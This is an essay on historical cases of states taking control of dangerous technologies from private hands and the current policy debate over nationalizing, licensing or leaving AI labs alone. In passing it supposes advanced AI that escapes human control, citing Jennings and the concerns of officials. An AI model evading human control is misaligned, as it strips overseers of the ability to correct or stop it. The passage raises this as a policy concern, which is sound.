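# When states take control of dangerous technologies from private hands: the historical cases and what they show about AI

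## What it means for a state to take control, and the cases compared

Governments have several times taken charge of a technology that private companies, inventors or amateurs had developed or supplied. In the first half of the twentieth century, the United States did so with radio, commercial aviation and atomic energy, Canada with uranium mining, and Germany with rocketry. State primacy is the view that government, rather than private developers, should make the main decisions about a technology. Someone who holds this view still has to choose a method, and the methods in the historical cases ranged from seizure to a system of permits. People often call several of these methods "nationalization".

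### Nationalization without a change of owner

Nationalization usually means that the state becomes the owner. Thomas M. Hanna, in *A History of Nationalization in the United States 1917–2009*, defines it more broadly as "the process of bringing previously privately controlled assets under public authority". Legal title usually passes to the state along with control, but Hanna also counts cases in which the government ran an enterprise without ever owning it. The definition excludes subsidies and rescue loans because they don't clearly shift ownership or control.

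The American railroads are the largest example. In December 1917 President Woodrow Wilson took control of almost all of them by executive order, after the competing companies had failed to coordinate wartime traffic. The government then ran the lines as one network, repaired the track, ordered thousands of cars and engines, and raised wages. The companies remained the legal owners, and the government paid them their average net operating income for the three years to June 1917. In 1918 the government used contracts to take control of the telephone and telegraph companies' operations and revenue. Michael Janson and Christopher Yoo, cited by Hanna, describe that takeover as closer to a change of management than of owner.

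Smith & Wesson is harder to classify. The War Department seized the arms maker in September 1918, during a dispute over workers the company had fired for joining a union. The company was still private on paper, but it had signed over title to its property, ran on federal money, and was allowed a profit of one dollar.

Hanna concedes that the definition leaves blurred lines and openly sympathizes with public ownership, and the paper argues for a federal takeover of fossil fuel companies. A wide definition makes the American record of nationalization look longer. Counting only transfers of title would exclude the railroads, which then made up about a twelfth of the national economy. The wide definition is still better for dangerous technologies, because what matters in practice is who decides what to build and who may use it, and legal title often doesn't determine either.

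### Five forms of control

Under ownership, the state holds title. It can buy from a willing seller, or it can expropriate, which means compelling the transfer, normally with compensation. The two differ less when the seller has no alternatives left. In 1939 the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, bought most of the Tennessee Electric Power Company's generating plants for about $78 million, after the company had lost its lawsuit against the Authority. The U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* went much further, giving a new agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, title to all present and future fissionable material in the country. (In the Act, this means material such as plutonium or enriched uranium that can release large amounts of energy by nuclear fission.) A private laboratory could hold some with the Commission's permission, but could not own it.

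State ownership can also be brief and end in a sale to a different private owner. Hanna recounts how the US government seized the American subsidiary of the German drug maker Merck during the First World War. In 1919 a group led by the former owners bought it back at auction, on condition that they cut their ties to the German parent.

Operational control means that the state runs an enterprise while its owners keep title. Captain Linwood Howeth describes a small, clear example in *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* (1963). In July 1915, while the United States was still neutral, the Navy took over a radio station at Sayville, Long Island, that exchanged messages with Germany. Navy staff operated it and censored the traffic. The company that owned the station still kept the accounts and received the revenue. Such owners no longer make the decisions, but they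 keep their income and can expect to get the business back. That helps to explain why the railroad companies, whose compensation was generous, resisted so little in 1917.

A state can also leave an industry's plants alone and acquire a scarce material that the industry needs, which is called an input monopoly. In a September 1944 letter to the American Ambassador in London, Paul-Henri Spaak, the Belgian Minister for Foreign Affairs, set out an agreement that gave Britain and the United States ore containing about 3.4 million pounds of uranium oxide from the Belgian Congo, and first refusal on the colony's uranium and thorium for the length of the contract and ten years more. The mining company kept its mine. With an input monopoly, a government does not have to inspect every laboratory that might misuse the material, but the monopoly lasts only until rivals find another supply. General Leslie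 Groves (1945), in a letter as Chairman of the Combined Development Trust, the joint buying agency, reported that the Trust's group of nations controlled 97% of output from the countries then producing uranium, but he ruled out ever controlling all of the world's uranium and thorium.

Licensing lets private parties own and operate a technology, but only with the state's permission and on its conditions. The *United States Radio Act of 1927* let companies use radio channels but not own them. A broadcasting license lasted at most three years, and applicants first had to sign away any claim to a frequency based on earlier use. A federal commission set each station's frequency, power and hours. License conditions can be light or heavy. American aviation law began in 1926 with permits for pilots and certificates for aircraft, but from 1938 a federal agency could also regulate fares and decide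 which routes an airline served, which left airlines with less control over their business.

A state can also license private operators while keeping the power to take over their operations. Section 6 of the Radio Act allowed the President to close any station or hand it to a government department, with compensation to the owner, once he had proclaimed that there was a war, a threat of war or another national emergency.

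The fifth form is direction of research by contract. The state pays for the work and sets its aims, and private or university staff carry it out. In 1946 Congress instructed the Atomic Energy Commission to support outside research this way. The contracts had to provide for reports and inspection, but they could not restrict the spread of scientific information beyond what the law already prohibited. Contractors who produced fissionable material worked under tighter terms. The Commission owned the plant, inspected it frequently, and had to approve any subcontracting.

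A contract gives the state much more control when the researcher can't refuse it and continue the work elsewhere. Rocket researchers in Germany lost that option in the 1930s. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission lists the Nazi government's opposition to private experiments among the reasons the country's main amateur rocket society collapsed in 1933. Many of its members later did rocket work for the state.

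Under Hanna's definition, ownership and operational control count as nationalization. Input monopolies, licenses and research contracts ordinarily do not, though any of them can leave a company with few decisions of its own. Governments also combined these forms of control. Under the Atomic Energy Act, the government took over atomic energy through four arrangements: state ownership of fissionable material, licenses for transfers of uranium ore, research contracts, and a power to buy or requisition the ore.

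### What made each technology dangerous

These technologies were considered dangerous for quite different reasons. With radio, the worries were interference and foreign ownership. In December 1916 Josephus Daniels, the Secretary of the Navy, urged Congress to buy out the commercial stations. Howeth gives the reasons as interference, duplicated effort and poor discipline on the air, and Daniels wanted the stations in government hands before any sign of war. By 1912 the only important American operating company left was a subsidiary of British Marconi, and during the war it could not produce an affidavit that American citizens owned more than half of its stock. Officials suspected that Britain, already dominant in undersea cables, meant to dominate radio too. Both concerns persisted after the war, when Congress gave the 1927 commission power to prevent interference and barred licenses for any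 company in which foreigners could vote more than a fifth of the stock.

Uranium worried officials because of the bomb. In the opening section of the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, Congress called the bomb's military significance "evident" but said nobody could yet determine how civilian atomic energy would affect society. It therefore expected to revise the law.

In aviation, the danger was crashing. Pilots in the early 1920s flew at 200 to 500 feet to follow roads and railways, and landed at night by the light of bonfires. Fatal accidents were routine, according to the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA's) *Brief History*. Many of the people at risk were the industry's own pilots and customers, which may be part of why aviation companies pressed for the federal law of 1926.

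The German Army took up rockets because it wanted a weapon, not because amateur rocketry was dangerous. One of the amateurs' test rockets did fall on a police station, and the local authorities restricted their work. *The True Story of How Nazis Invented the Space Program*, in *The Forward*, traces the Army's interest to the 1919 Treaty of Versailles, which limited German armaments but did not explicitly ban rockets.

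Critics of the arms makers objected less to the weapons than to the sellers' motives. A US Senate committee under Gerald Nye investigated the industry from 1934 to 1936 and recommended government control or ownership, which it hoped would make American involvement in foreign wars less likely, according to the Boston Public Library. The U.S. Capitol Visitor Center reports that the committee found arms companies had made large profits from the First World War, but found little evidence that they had conspired to draw the country into it.

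These differences affect how much control a danger calls for. A radio station that jams its neighbors does limited harm, and a regulator can revoke its license afterwards, but revoking a license would not contain the danger of a privately built atomic bomb. The 1946 Act roughly followed this logic. It let private parties own a facility capable of making fissionable material only if the facility served research and was too small to yield enough for a weapon within a reasonable time. If the worry is that an owner is foreign or greedy, a change of owner might resolve it without any lasting role for the state.

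### The cases side by side

The table sets out seven cases in order of date. All but two are purely American.

| Case | Date | Private holder | Form of control | Immediate occasion | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navy wireless, United States | April 1917 | Commercial operators, chiefly American Marconi and Federal Telegraph; amateurs | Operational control, then purchase of most coastal stations | Declaration of war on Germany | Just under three years for stations still in private title |
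| Commercial aviation, United States | 1926–1938 | Airlines, aircraft makers, pilots | Licensing; from 1938 also control of fares and routes | Frequent crashes and requests from the industry | Safety licensing continues; economic deregulation came in 1978 |
| Radio Act, United States | 1927 | Broadcasters and other station operators | Licensing | Interference between stations | Continues under a 1934 law |
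| Rocketry, Germany | 1930s | Amateur societies | Research under Army direction; suppression of private experiments | The Army's search for weapons that Versailles had not banned | Until Germany's defeat in 1945 |
| Arms makers, United States | 1934–1936 | Private munitions companies | Ownership or strict control, as proposals only | Senate inquiry into the industry and its war profits | Nationalization never took effect |
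| Uranium, Canada and the Belgian Congo | 1944 | Eldorado (Canada); Union Minière (Congo) | Expropriation of Eldorado; input monopoly over Congo ore | The Allied atomic bomb project | Eldorado: still in state hands in 1962. Congo: the contract period plus ten years |
| Atomic Energy Act, United States | 1946 | Few, since the wartime bomb project was the government's own; some contractors, laboratories and ore dealers | Ownership, licensing, research contracts | The bomb, and the need for a peacetime law | State title to all fissionable material until 1964; regulation continues |

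The last column leaves out that different forms of control ended at different times within a single case. At midnight on February 29, 1920, the Navy returned the stations it had operated but not bought, as Howeth records. It had bought most of the coastal stations, though, and it continued to carry commercial messages in places that private companies did not serve. In 1964, Congress dropped the rule that all special nuclear material must belong to the United States. The same law left the government's regulatory powers unchanged, according to the statutory notes that CustomsMobile reproduces. Airlines regained commercial freedom after 1978, but the FAA continued to certify every new carrier. Broadcasting has been under a licensing law continuously since 1927, currently the *Communications Act of 1934*, according to the Museum of Broadcast Communications.

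In the American cases, licensing outlasted the stronger forms of control, perhaps partly because of how each began. Wilson justified seizing the radio stations by the war with Germany, and that justification weakened once the war was over, whereas crowded airwaves and unsafe aircraft were permanent problems. The pattern does not always hold, since Canada expropriated Eldorado in wartime and still owned it long after the war ended.

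Even the date when control began depends on the form of control. *The Development of the Canadian Uranium Industry* (1962) dates the Canadian government's dominance of uranium production and marketing to 1942, and its takeover of all of Eldorado's shares to January 1944. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Eldorado Gold Mines Limited* likewise separates a secret purchase in 1942 from nationalization in 1944. The table uses 1944 because the compulsory transfer of the shares happened that year.

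Private companies now build the most capable AI systems. In the debate over who should control these systems, some people cite the Atomic Energy Act and the wartime takeovers as precedents for government leadership of AI. Others use the same history to argue for licensing, or for keeping the state out.

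## The argument that history supports state leadership of AI

People who want the government to lead the development of AI often start from the atomic bomb. Laid out in full, their argument has four premises:

1. States have ended up in control of the technologies that bear decisively on national security.
2. Private owners did not deserve trust with something so dangerous, and could not defend it against foreign powers.
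3. Only a state could bind every developer at once.
4. Advanced AI is a technology of this kind.

Some advocates conclude that governments will take control of AI, and others conclude that they should. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, draws both conclusions from all four premises. In *IV. The Project* (2024), a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness*, he expects the US government to take charge of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at almost any intellectual task, and then superintelligence, which would far surpass them.

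### Whether states really end up in control

Grogan (2026) makes the broadest version of the historical argument in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*. In a section titled "A Predictable Assertion of Control", Grogan argues that governments took control of nuclear technology, the internet, space launch, telecommunications and cryptography, though by a different route in each case. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, treats the private development of AI as a break with precedent, citing nuclear weapons, space exploration and telecommunications.

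Grogan claims only that governments gained authority over the national security uses of each technology, and he explicitly excludes ownership of the underlying science. The US government, for instance, has classified networks separate from the public internet, but it doesn't run the public internet. Grogan himself says that cryptography spread beyond regulators' reach. A government could have this much authority over AI while private companies still made most of the decisions about what to build, which is well short of state primacy.

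The most famous examples also aren't takeovers. The bomb was a government project from the beginning, and the Defense Department's research agency funded the work that led to the internet. AI is already in private hands, so the wireless stations and the uranium mines are closer precedents for it than the Manhattan Project.

The pattern also depends on which technologies are counted. *An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable* points out that armies depend on electricity, steel, explosives and computing, yet the government is only a customer for these, and often not the largest one. A defender of the pattern could answer that a steelworks can't destroy a city. That is fair, but it limits the pattern to unusually dangerous technologies, so the argument then depends on whether AI is one of them.

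### Why advocates distrust private control

Aschenbrenner compares a chief executive in charge of superintelligence to a private citizen in command of the nuclear arsenal, and thinks the executive might be able to overthrow the US government. He doesn't expect companies' internal checks to help because, he says, the special governance structures of AI labs collapsed the first time anyone tested them. Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, thinks this refers to the OpenAI crisis of November 2023. The board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, then reinstated him within five days, after about 700 employees threatened to resign.

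The journalist Spencer Ackerman makes an angrier case in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), where he calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that the country can't leave to oligarchs. He attacks a draft bill from Anthropic under which regulators would block a model only if it risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing a billion dollars of damage. Ackerman treats the threshold as permission for any smaller harm, which is an ungenerous reading of a rule about when to block a release. He has a better point about secrecy. Some AI researchers say in public that their work could kill everyone, and people outside the labs can't tell whether they are sincere or trying to impress investors.

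The other half of the worry is that a model's weights could be stolen. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model. Aschenbrenner thinks private companies could not keep the weights of a superintelligence from Chinese intelligence, and that this alone is nearly enough to justify a government project. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a report by the research organization RAND that partly supports this view. According to the report, stopping a determined state from stealing weights may be impossible without government assistance. But a government can assist a company by vetting its staff and guarding its data centers without deciding what it builds.

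### Whether only a state could bind everyone

Aschenbrenner argues that a lab might want to give up part of its lead to work on safety, but that competition could push all the labs to keep racing. He considers ordinary regulation too slow for a period when AI systems would be rapidly improving AI itself. He wants a single chain of command to make decisions such as whether to delay a training run by three months because safety measurements look ambiguous, even as intelligence reports indicate that China has stolen the weights.

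A government can impose such a delay on companies in its own territory. Hastings-Woodhouse describes how the US government might use the Defense Production Act to monopolize the computing power needed for the largest training runs. The Act lets the president direct private industry for national defense, but lawyers and others dispute whether it could be used this way. Such control would be an input monopoly, like the Allied uranium purchases of 1944.

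Foreign developers are harder to control. Aschenbrenner would offer other countries a share of the peaceful benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects, as the United States did with civilian nuclear technology in the 1950s, and would enforce the arrangement if necessary. But Chinese companies already release capable models whose weights anyone can download. National control might therefore stop a race among American companies, but it wouldn't restrain every developer without an international agreement or heavy coercion.

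The main weakness in comparing AI to the bomb is that model weights are easy to copy. Aschenbrenner calls AGI "more like nukes than the internet" because he expects it to decide wars. Dubach objects that nuclear weapons need uranium-235 or plutonium-239, which states could control, whereas people can copy stolen weights without limit. Easy copying makes theft more dangerous, which strengthens the case for government security, but it also makes a monopoly harder to keep.

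Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. Poneman (2024) argues in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa* that the analogy breaks down quickly, but that some institutions that grew out of the Manhattan Project could still be useful for AI.

### What the advocates want the state to do

Charles Jennings, who once ran an AI company, wanted the government to nationalize only the most advanced models. In *There's Only One Way To Control AI*, a 2023 essay for Politico, he wrote that leaving AI to the market would be like President Truman handing nuclear bombs to Westinghouse. He proposed a "Humane AI Commission" of experts, kept as far from party politics as possible. He rejected a pause on AI development because China would gain most from it, and he thought ordinary regulation could not deal with AI that escaped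 human control.

Jennings modeled the commission loosely on the Atomic Energy Commission, which owned the core of the nuclear enterprise and contracted out most of the work (Tanglao 2024, *To Whom Does the World Belong*). He has since moderated his position, moving from ownership to licensing in the terms of the historical cases. By June 2026, according to Ufberg's *What AI nationalization could really look like*, he favored something like drug approval, in which companies keep their models but must convince expert reviewers that the most powerful ones are safe.

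In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue for nationalization for reasons that have little to do with danger. They say the two companies may never make enough money to satisfy investors, although the public values their products. If the companies fail, Schneier and Sanders want the government to take them over and split them into research operations resembling the national laboratories and data centers run like public water or power utilities. They cite as precedents the public institutions behind American advances in spaceflight, telecommunications and nuclear power.

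These precedents are decent evidence that public institutions can do good research, but not that a state can contain a dangerous technology. Schneier and Sanders's argument doesn't depend on containment, since they consider AGI a fanciful goal. A practical difficulty with their plan is that it would cut the pay of the companies' scientists and engineers, whom they call remarkably talented, to civil service levels and let anyone dissatisfied leave.

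Other proposals on the left are also more about money than danger. Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats the AI boom as an economic liability that the government will eventually have to deal with. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of each large AI company, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026).

Altman has shown some sympathy for state leadership too. In a question session on X in late February 2026, he wrote that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. He added that this didn't seem very likely on the current trajectory, and that a close partnership between governments and AI companies was very important. The remark isn't strong evidence of what OpenAI wants, because Altman had an obvious reason to sound respectful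 of government. He was defending a new Pentagon contract that he admitted the company had rushed, as Fortune's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal* (2026) reported.

### How Aschenbrenner's forecast has fared

Aschenbrenner expected the mood in Washington to turn somber around 2026 or 2027, and some form of government AGI project to be under way by 2027 or 2028. He predicted that a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site and that the leading labs would merge more or less voluntarily. Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and democratic countries would form a coalition.

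His forecasts about the technology have been good, but his political forecasts have been much worse. Dubach credits him with anticipating models that reason longer before answering, and with seeing early that electricity would limit data center growth. But by May 2026 Dubach found no merger, no trillions and no coalition, and the US government had loosened its controls on chip exports. In June OpenAI and Anthropic each filed to sell shares to the public, which companies don't usually do when they are about to join a national defense project.

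The nearest thing to a single government project to build AGI is the Genesis Mission, a program for using AI in science that President Trump launched in November 2025 in language that recalled the Manhattan Project. The Energy Department leads it, and federal agencies have committed over $5 billion to 278 research projects, according to *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026). The government's website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, describes a collaboration between 15 agencies, industry, universities and the national laboratories. Neither account describes anything like a single project to build AGI.

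Still, the deadline hasn't passed, and *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* reasonably grades the forecast as open. Aschenbrenner also expected the government to be late. After Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt about the bomb in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 of research money, and the full-scale effort began only in December 1941. If AI follows the same course, slow progress so far doesn't rule out a sudden mobilization in 2027.

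A bigger problem is that the forecast is vague about what would fulfill it. Aschenbrenner says the project needn't involve literal nationalization and might look like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. Defense contracts with AI companies have grown since he wrote, and Ufberg reports that in June 2026 Trump created a voluntary 30-day federal review of advanced models before release. If such arrangements count, the forecast is already partly right, but if it requires merged labs and trillions of dollars from Congress, it will probably miss its dates.

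### From "will" to "should"

The prediction that states will take over and the claim that they should need different premises.

| Premise | Does the prediction need it? | Does the recommendation need it? |
|---|---|---|
| States end up controlling technologies decisive for security | Yes | No |
| Private owners are untrustworthy or can't keep the technology safe | No, though officials may act because they believe it | Yes |
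| Only the state can bind every developer | No, though officials may act because they believe it | Yes |
| AI is a technology of this kind | Officials must believe it | Yes |
| The state would do better than private companies under regulation (usually unstated) | No | Yes |

Officials might take over a company because of a mistaken fear, or for reasons that have little to do with safety. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* expects governments to take a harder line once a model becomes strategically indispensable and its developer still claims a veto over military uses. That prediction could come true even if the developer were trustworthy. State control could also be the right policy even if no state had ever taken over a technology.

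Some people accept one claim without the other. Altman thinks a government project might be better but doubts it will happen. Alex Karp, who runs the defense software company Palantir, predicts full nationalization within two years, according to The Next Web's *Palantir's Karp says Sanders will regret only asking for 50%* (2026). He means it as a warning to other executives.

So the recommendation that states should lead on AI doesn't follow from the prediction that they will take control of it. A long list of takeovers can show that states tend to take control, but not that they use it well. Such a list would include the seizure of Smith & Wesson, even though the reason for it was a labor dispute. To support state leadership, the historical cases would have to show that governments contained a danger after taking over, and that milder measures would have failed.

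Aschenbrenner calls his main claim descriptive, and writes that a government project is inevitable but that "whether it's good is not". One of his two arguments for supporting the project is that if it is coming anyway, the government had better start early, while there is time to improve security and build a competent organization. This argument works only if the project is inevitable. If it isn't, urging officials to begin could bring about a project that nobody needed. Hastings-Woodhouse, who takes no position on whether a centralized project is likely or desirable, warns that a careless one could do more damage to national security than the present arrangement. She proposes safeguards in case a project goes ahead, including risk thresholds at which work must stop and a board with legal authority to refuse new training runs.

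Aschenbrenner's other argument is better, because it concerns how institutions behave once they have power. He argues that American courts, elections and military norms have restrained the government for more than two centuries, while the labs' own structures failed immediately. Dubach replies that a conservative who trusted old institutions would also distrust a rapid concentration of power, and would prefer slower state involvement and several private projects. The Manhattan Project is an awkward precedent for this argument too, since Congress and even the Vice President didn't know about it, as Aschenbrenner himself notes. He suggests Senate confirmation for the key officials of an AI project.

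Much then depends on who is in office. Aschenbrenner says the country will need the government for this regardless of the administration. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, fears what nationalization would mean under leaders such as Donald Trump or Vladimir Putin, according to the essay that Tanglao excerpts.

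## The arguments for regulation short of takeover and against state control

Advocates of regulation say that governments usually leave a technology in private hands and steer its owners with licenses, contracts and reviews, and that this would also be the better policy for AI. Critics draw on the same history to argue that state control protects established companies, slows useful work and gives politicians a tool they will use for their own ends.

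### Soft nationalization

Soft nationalization means growing state control over AI companies through contracts, orders and review, without state ownership. People who expect it share Aschenbrenner's premise that AI will matter enormously for national security, but they expect officials to add measures one at a time as their worries grow, rather than respond with one consolidated project. They see no clear point at which regulation would turn into nationalization.

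The mildest measures would make companies report large training runs or give officials early access to new models. Later the government might require security clearances for researchers, require its approval before training runs, or station its own staff permanently in the labs, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does at power plants. It could go as far as choosing a company's executives.

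Part of the case for this forecast is ideological. American officials generally credit competition for the country's lead in AI, and a single project would remove competitors and reduce the number of approaches being tried. The industry is also far larger and more integrated with the rest of the economy than atomic research was in the 1940s. Microsoft, Google and Meta are each worth more than a trillion dollars, and their AI work is closely tied to their other products. Buying a specialist lab has also become very expensive. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) reports that Anthropic went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion.

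State ownership may also be unnecessary. If officials mainly want to keep models from China and to prevent cyberattacks and new weapons, they can write rules about security, customers and exports, and leave ordinary commercial uses alone.

Cost is a weaker argument against state control than it looks, because a government can run a company without buying it, as Wilson did with the railroads. Officials who believed that superintelligence would decide the next war, or might escape human control, would probably find the money and the legal authority, and they could overcome most of the political obstacles.

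Defenders of the forecast reply that politicians will take several years to become that alarmed and will try lighter measures in the meantime. How well those measures work would then influence whether the government goes further. This is plausible, but it assumes that AI develops slowly enough to give politicians that time.

The term "nationalization" is too loose, because it can cover measures as different as a reporting rule and a government veto over a company's chief executive. Most American industries operate under heavy regulation without anyone calling them nationalized. Someone who would accept outside monitoring might well oppose it if it were called nationalization.

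Events in 2026 fit the forecast only partly. In *Locked Down*, Leicht describes control over AI policy moving from technology entrepreneurs to intelligence agencies, and officials considering restrictions on open-source models. Leicht attributes this to hurried improvisation rather than a plan. Gadinis (2026) reports in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* that Anthropic confined its most capable model to a small group of cybersecurity partners in April and widened access in July only after the federal government had approved.

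But President Trump has also said that the United States opposes "anything to control" AI, as Kornbluh reports. *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'* (Ma, 2026) reports that Trump has considered public stakes in AI companies. Such stakes would be a step toward ownership. So far, federal control has grown in some areas and not in others, and has not escalated steadily as in the forecast.

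### A commission for AI

Predicting that governments will regulate AI companies rather than take them over is different from arguing that they should. In *The AI Regulatory Commission*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2026) argues that Congress should create a new agency immediately, citing the NRC and the Environmental Protection Agency as precedents. He offers sixteen design notes, which he calls preliminary, incomplete and tentative.

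The commission would have about five members, because a group deliberates more and brings in more perspectives than a single head. It could investigate companies, require regular reports from them, write binding rules and impose fines, and courts could review both the rules and the fines. It could issue emergency orders if a threat were imminent or catastrophic. Sunstein also suggests that the commission might have to report on AI's dangers within 90 days of being set up, perhaps in classified and unclassified versions.

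He leaves open whether companies would need a license, whereas the aviation and radio laws of the 1920s required permission in advance. A commission without the power to require licenses would mostly act after a company had trained or released a model. The emergency orders would help only if the commission learned of the danger in time.

Other proposals are stricter about approval before release. A former safety lead at OpenAI wants AI regulated like nuclear power plants, with "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" before a release (Chen 2026, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*). Gadinis notes that Senator John Thune wants an office that could block a model's release.

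In *AI Regulation and the China Question*, Sunstein (2026) rejects the common objection that American rules make no sense unless China adopts them too. He compares them to the Clean Air Act, which the United States had good reason to pass without waiting for China, because Americans breathe the cleaner air whatever China does. The comparison works well for harms that American companies cause at home, but less well for a rule that would delay the most capable American models, because one worry about such a rule is that a Chinese developer would get ahead.

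### Who would control the regulator

Sunstein would like the commission to be independent of the president, but he doubts that Congress still has the power to make it so. According to Gadinis, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve has answered to the White House since the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026. Sunstein suggests that a president could publicly promise not to fire commissioners without good cause, though he acknowledges that nobody could enforce the promise.

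Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, concludes that standards for AI should come from outside the government. He points out that companies already have internal safety procedures. Through its review of sensitive uses, Microsoft has handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019, and it once refused to put real-time facial recognition on police body cameras. In his view, the companies lack anyone independent to check that they follow their procedures. He proposes a written standard and a corps of auditors, modeled on accounting.

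The accounting precedent supports state power more than Gadinis suggests. Professional bodies set up an international committee for accounting standards in 1973, and by his own account it remained an industry club for 25 years. It became independent only after the US Securities and Exchange Commission refused to recognize its rules unless it did. A private AI standard would probably also need a regulator strong enough to reject it, and after *Slaughter* that regulator would answer to the president.

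Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed an arrangement that falls between a commission and private auditing. He wants a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which brokers fund and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises. AI companies would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous capabilities. Submission would be voluntary at first but later required for deployment in the United States, which would amount to licensing.

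Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026), think such a body could work but see several difficulties. Industry money could compromise its judgment, as fees from bond issuers compromised the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Its access to every leading lab's unreleased models would make it an obvious target for spies. There is also no settled science of testing the most capable models. A government-owned project would have the same problem with testing, since the officials running the labs would also need to know whether a model was safe.

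### The case against state control

The most developed recent case against state control comes from Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. Responding in June 2026 to proposals such as Senator Sanders's, he argued against equity stakes and profit-sharing "partnerships" as well as full nationalization.

Thierer argues on economic grounds that nobody knows in advance which AI systems will be useful, and that competing companies find out by trial and error. Officials who owned or directed the industry would have to choose the winners themselves, which would give companies a reason to try to please those officials rather than customers. He thinks this would also weaken the United States against China, because he credits American technological leadership to private investment and experiment.

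Thierer's best historical evidence is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled airline fares and routes. The economist Alfred Kahn had argued in 1971 that a commission responsible for an industry's performance depends on the existing companies to deliver it, and so comes to confuse their interests with the public's. President Carter later asked Kahn to help fix the Board. Kahn decided that the airlines' influence was so entrenched that the government should abolish the Board. Thierer sees the same pattern in communications, where licensing and controls on prices and entry protected regional and national monopolies.

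Thierer is most persuasive about politics. The Trump administration holds a special stake in the partnership between Nippon Steel and U.S. Steel, and has used it to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. Brendan Carr, who chairs the Federal Communications Commission, has threatened broadcasters' licenses because he disliked their coverage of the Iran war and a late-night host's jokes about Trump. A government with similar power over AI companies could influence their models' answers. The Carr example is particularly awkward for advocates of regulation because his threat relied on licensing, which is a form of regulation, and didn't require state ownership.

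The Cato Institute's *AI Should Answer to Users, Not Washington* (2026) applies the same concern to government powers other than ownership. It calls on Congress to reject federal stakes in AI companies and to clarify the limits of executive agencies' existing powers over them.

The damage Kahn described, however, came from the Civil Aeronautics Board's control over fares and routes, so it isn't an argument against all aviation regulation. Safety licensing continued after that control ended. A regulator that judged only whether an AI model was dangerous would have less opportunity to protect established companies, though an expensive approval process could still keep small ones out.

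Thierer also says very little about catastrophic risk. He accepts broad taxes and "generally applicable regulations", meaning rules that don't single out AI. Such rules might deal with fraud or discrimination, but they would mostly punish a company after the harm, which is inadequate if the harm is an engineered pandemic. Someone who thinks such disasters are very unlikely can reasonably accept Thierer's conclusion, and much of the disagreement between Thierer and Aschenbrenner is about how likely they are.

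### The Atomic Energy Commission as a warning

James Erwin of Americans for Tax Reform makes a more explicitly historical argument in *History shows that nationalizing AI will likely suffocate US innovation* (The Hill, 2023). His main example is the Atomic Energy Commission, which others had proposed as a model for AI. He says it put weapons ahead of cheap electricity, tested bombs within sight of Las Vegas and lied about it, and made islands near Bikini Atoll uninhabitable. By the 1970s, in his account, its environmental record had so discredited nuclear power that the government replaced the commission with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

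Erwin prefers market-driven experiment under light regulation, but his example supports licensing at least as well. He credits the NRC with correcting course and allowing most of today's American nuclear plants to be built, and the NRC licenses plants that other organizations own. However, he blames the industry's decline since 1990 on later overregulation and public backlash against the NRC's predecessor.

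His other two examples are weaker. The Defense Department limited its early computer network, ARPANET, to its contractors, and outsiders built their own networks until a common language linked them all in 1983. Erwin concludes that government control delayed the internet by as much as 17 years. But he counts from 1966, when work on the prototype began, which assumes that a universal network could have existed that year.

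He also recalls that Samuel Langley of the Smithsonian spent the modern equivalent of $1.6 million of federal money on a flying machine that fell into the Potomac nine days before the Wright brothers flew. Langley's failure is evidence against expecting too much from government research, but it isn't evidence about state control, because nobody stopped the Wrights from flying.

### Doubting the nuclear analogy without opposing regulation

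Rebecca Gibbons also thinks that the Manhattan Project is a poor guide to AI policy, but she wants the government to do more. She compares the heads of AI companies with the American president, who alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. Gibbons considers the analogy useful in one respect, which is that a single person makes a decision that could affect millions. The harm from releasing a model is less direct, because it comes later, when other people use the model to attack infrastructure or develop biological weapons. She wants to give the US government time to address the dangers of advanced AI.

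Gibbons and Thierer both distrust concentrated power, but Thierer fears officials who could decide what models say, while Gibbons fears executives who can release a dangerous model on their own authority. Thierer's remedy, more competing companies, would not address Gibbons's concern and could make it worse by increasing the number of people who can release such a model.

Her comparison also counts against handing AI to the state. The government has a monopoly on nuclear weapons, and the president has sole authority over them. Members of Congress have proposed legislation to limit that authority. A government AI project could concentrate power in the same way unless the law required several people to agree.

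Like Gibbons, LaRoche and Panda (2026) doubt the analogy between AI and nuclear weapons but support government action. In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, they argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks, as it was with nuclear weapons.

### Six questions for the historical cases

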